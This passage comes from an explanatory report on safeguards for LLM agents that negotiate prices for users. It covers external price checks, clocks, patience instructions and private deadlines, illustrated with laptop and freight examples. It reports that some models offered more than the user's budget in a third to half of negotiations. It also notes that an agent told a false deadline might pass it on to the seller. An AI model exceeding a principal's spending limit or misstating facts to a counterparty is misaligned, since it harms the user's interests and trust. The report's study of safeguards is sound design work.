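| Price check outside the model | Blocks only prices beyond the limit | Can cause a few | Researchers have used such checks, but haven't compared agents with and without one |
| Visible clock | Unknown | Reduces them for some models | Tested for missed deals only |
| Instruction to be patient | Probably reduces it | Probably causes more | Partly tested |
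| Private deadline before the real one | Can increase it | Should reduce them | Reasoning only |

#### A price check outside the model

A price check is a program that reads each offer before it goes out and blocks any that breaks the user's limit. It needs offers in a form a program can read. In Bergemann and colleagues' system, an agent makes a binding offer with one command and chats with another, so software can check the price without interpreting prose. The check wouldn't stop the agent from writing "we could probably manage $800" in the chat.

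The case for a budget check is strongest when the other side keeps refusing. Against Liu and colleagues' unyielding seller, the untrained Qwen model offered more than its budget in 36.7% of negotiations and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 52.0%, while GPT-5.4 never did. The check may rarely be needed for a strong model, but it takes almost no computation to run.

How a system handles a blocked offer matters more near a deadline. If the laptop buyer's agent has an $830 offer blocked in round ten, it needs time to send another. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues' software gave an LLM two more attempts after an invalid move and then ended that negotiation. A safer design would automatically send a permitted price, such as the agent's previous offer.

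The check also doesn't stop an agent from conceding everything the limit allows. In the freight tournament, Qwen 2.5 7B, acting as a carrier, won a load every day but charged on average $136 less than the route's reference price. The software let it go no more than 7.5% below that price, or about $140 on a typical route, so it was selling for nearly the lowest price allowed.

A user can get more protection by entering a figure below the true limit. The laptop buyer might let the agent spend up to $700 alone and require approval for anything between $700 and $800. A seller who waits for round ten then gets $700 unless the buyer approves more. But the buyer could miss the deal by not answering before the round ends. When other sellers are available, the check should use the lower limit they justify.

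#### Patience and clocks

Liu's trained buyer learned from its rewards to hold firm. Telling an agent to be patient is cheaper than training it, and announced patience strongly affected how Liang and Xu's agents divided the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues' 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025 offer some indirect support, since models that bargained for more rounds tended to get a larger share and make more deals. But every model had the same strategic advice, so the result reflects differences between models, not the effect of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues' firmer prompt also made GPT-5 lose some deals, so a buyer with only one possible seller should probably be more careful with such an instruction than a buyer with several.

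Telling agents how much time remains raised some models' deal rates considerably, but nobody has measured whether it also makes them overpay. Sehgal and colleagues chose a contract with several issues partly because time pressure in a price-only negotiation mainly changes the size of the concessions. If an agent is negotiating only the price of a laptop, a countdown might therefore do little except make it raise its offers faster.

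An agent could combine the formula and the clock by letting the program that sets the price read the clock while hiding it from the LLM that writes the messages. The LLM then couldn't react to time running out or reveal how much was left, though it might miss a good moment to say that an offer was final. This suggestion and the following remedy for slow models rest only on reasoning. On de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' workstation, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took an average of 92 seconds per reply against a 90-second limit, and it won a load on 2.5% of days. Showing the model a clock wouldn't have sped up the hardware, but a backup program could have sent an offer from a formula at second 85.

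#### An earlier private deadline

The user might also give the agent a deadline earlier than the real one. This leaves spare time in case the agent miscounts or the seller answers late. But it can raise the price, because an agent that follows a time-dependent concession curve concedes faster when it thinks it has less time.

When the laptop buyer and seller both have a beta of 0.5 and ten rounds, they agree on $708 in round eight. If the buyer's agent believes it has only eight rounds, it offers $730 in round seven. The seller asks for $753, and the agent accepts because its next offer would have been $800. The two spare rounds therefore cost the buyer $45. If the seller refuses every offer, the agent reaches $800 in round eight instead of round ten.

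The earlier deadline protects the buyer's money only if it comes with a lower limit. The agent could stop at $700 in round eight and ask the buyer whether to use the last two rounds to go higher. A seller who deals with the same agent again may learn that the round-eight offer isn't final and wait for a higher one. An LLM agent that believes the false deadline may also repeat it to the seller, unknowingly lying on the buyer's behalf. The buyer can avoid this by giving the agent the true deadline and telling it to aim to finish two rounds early, but the agent can then reveal the true deadline.
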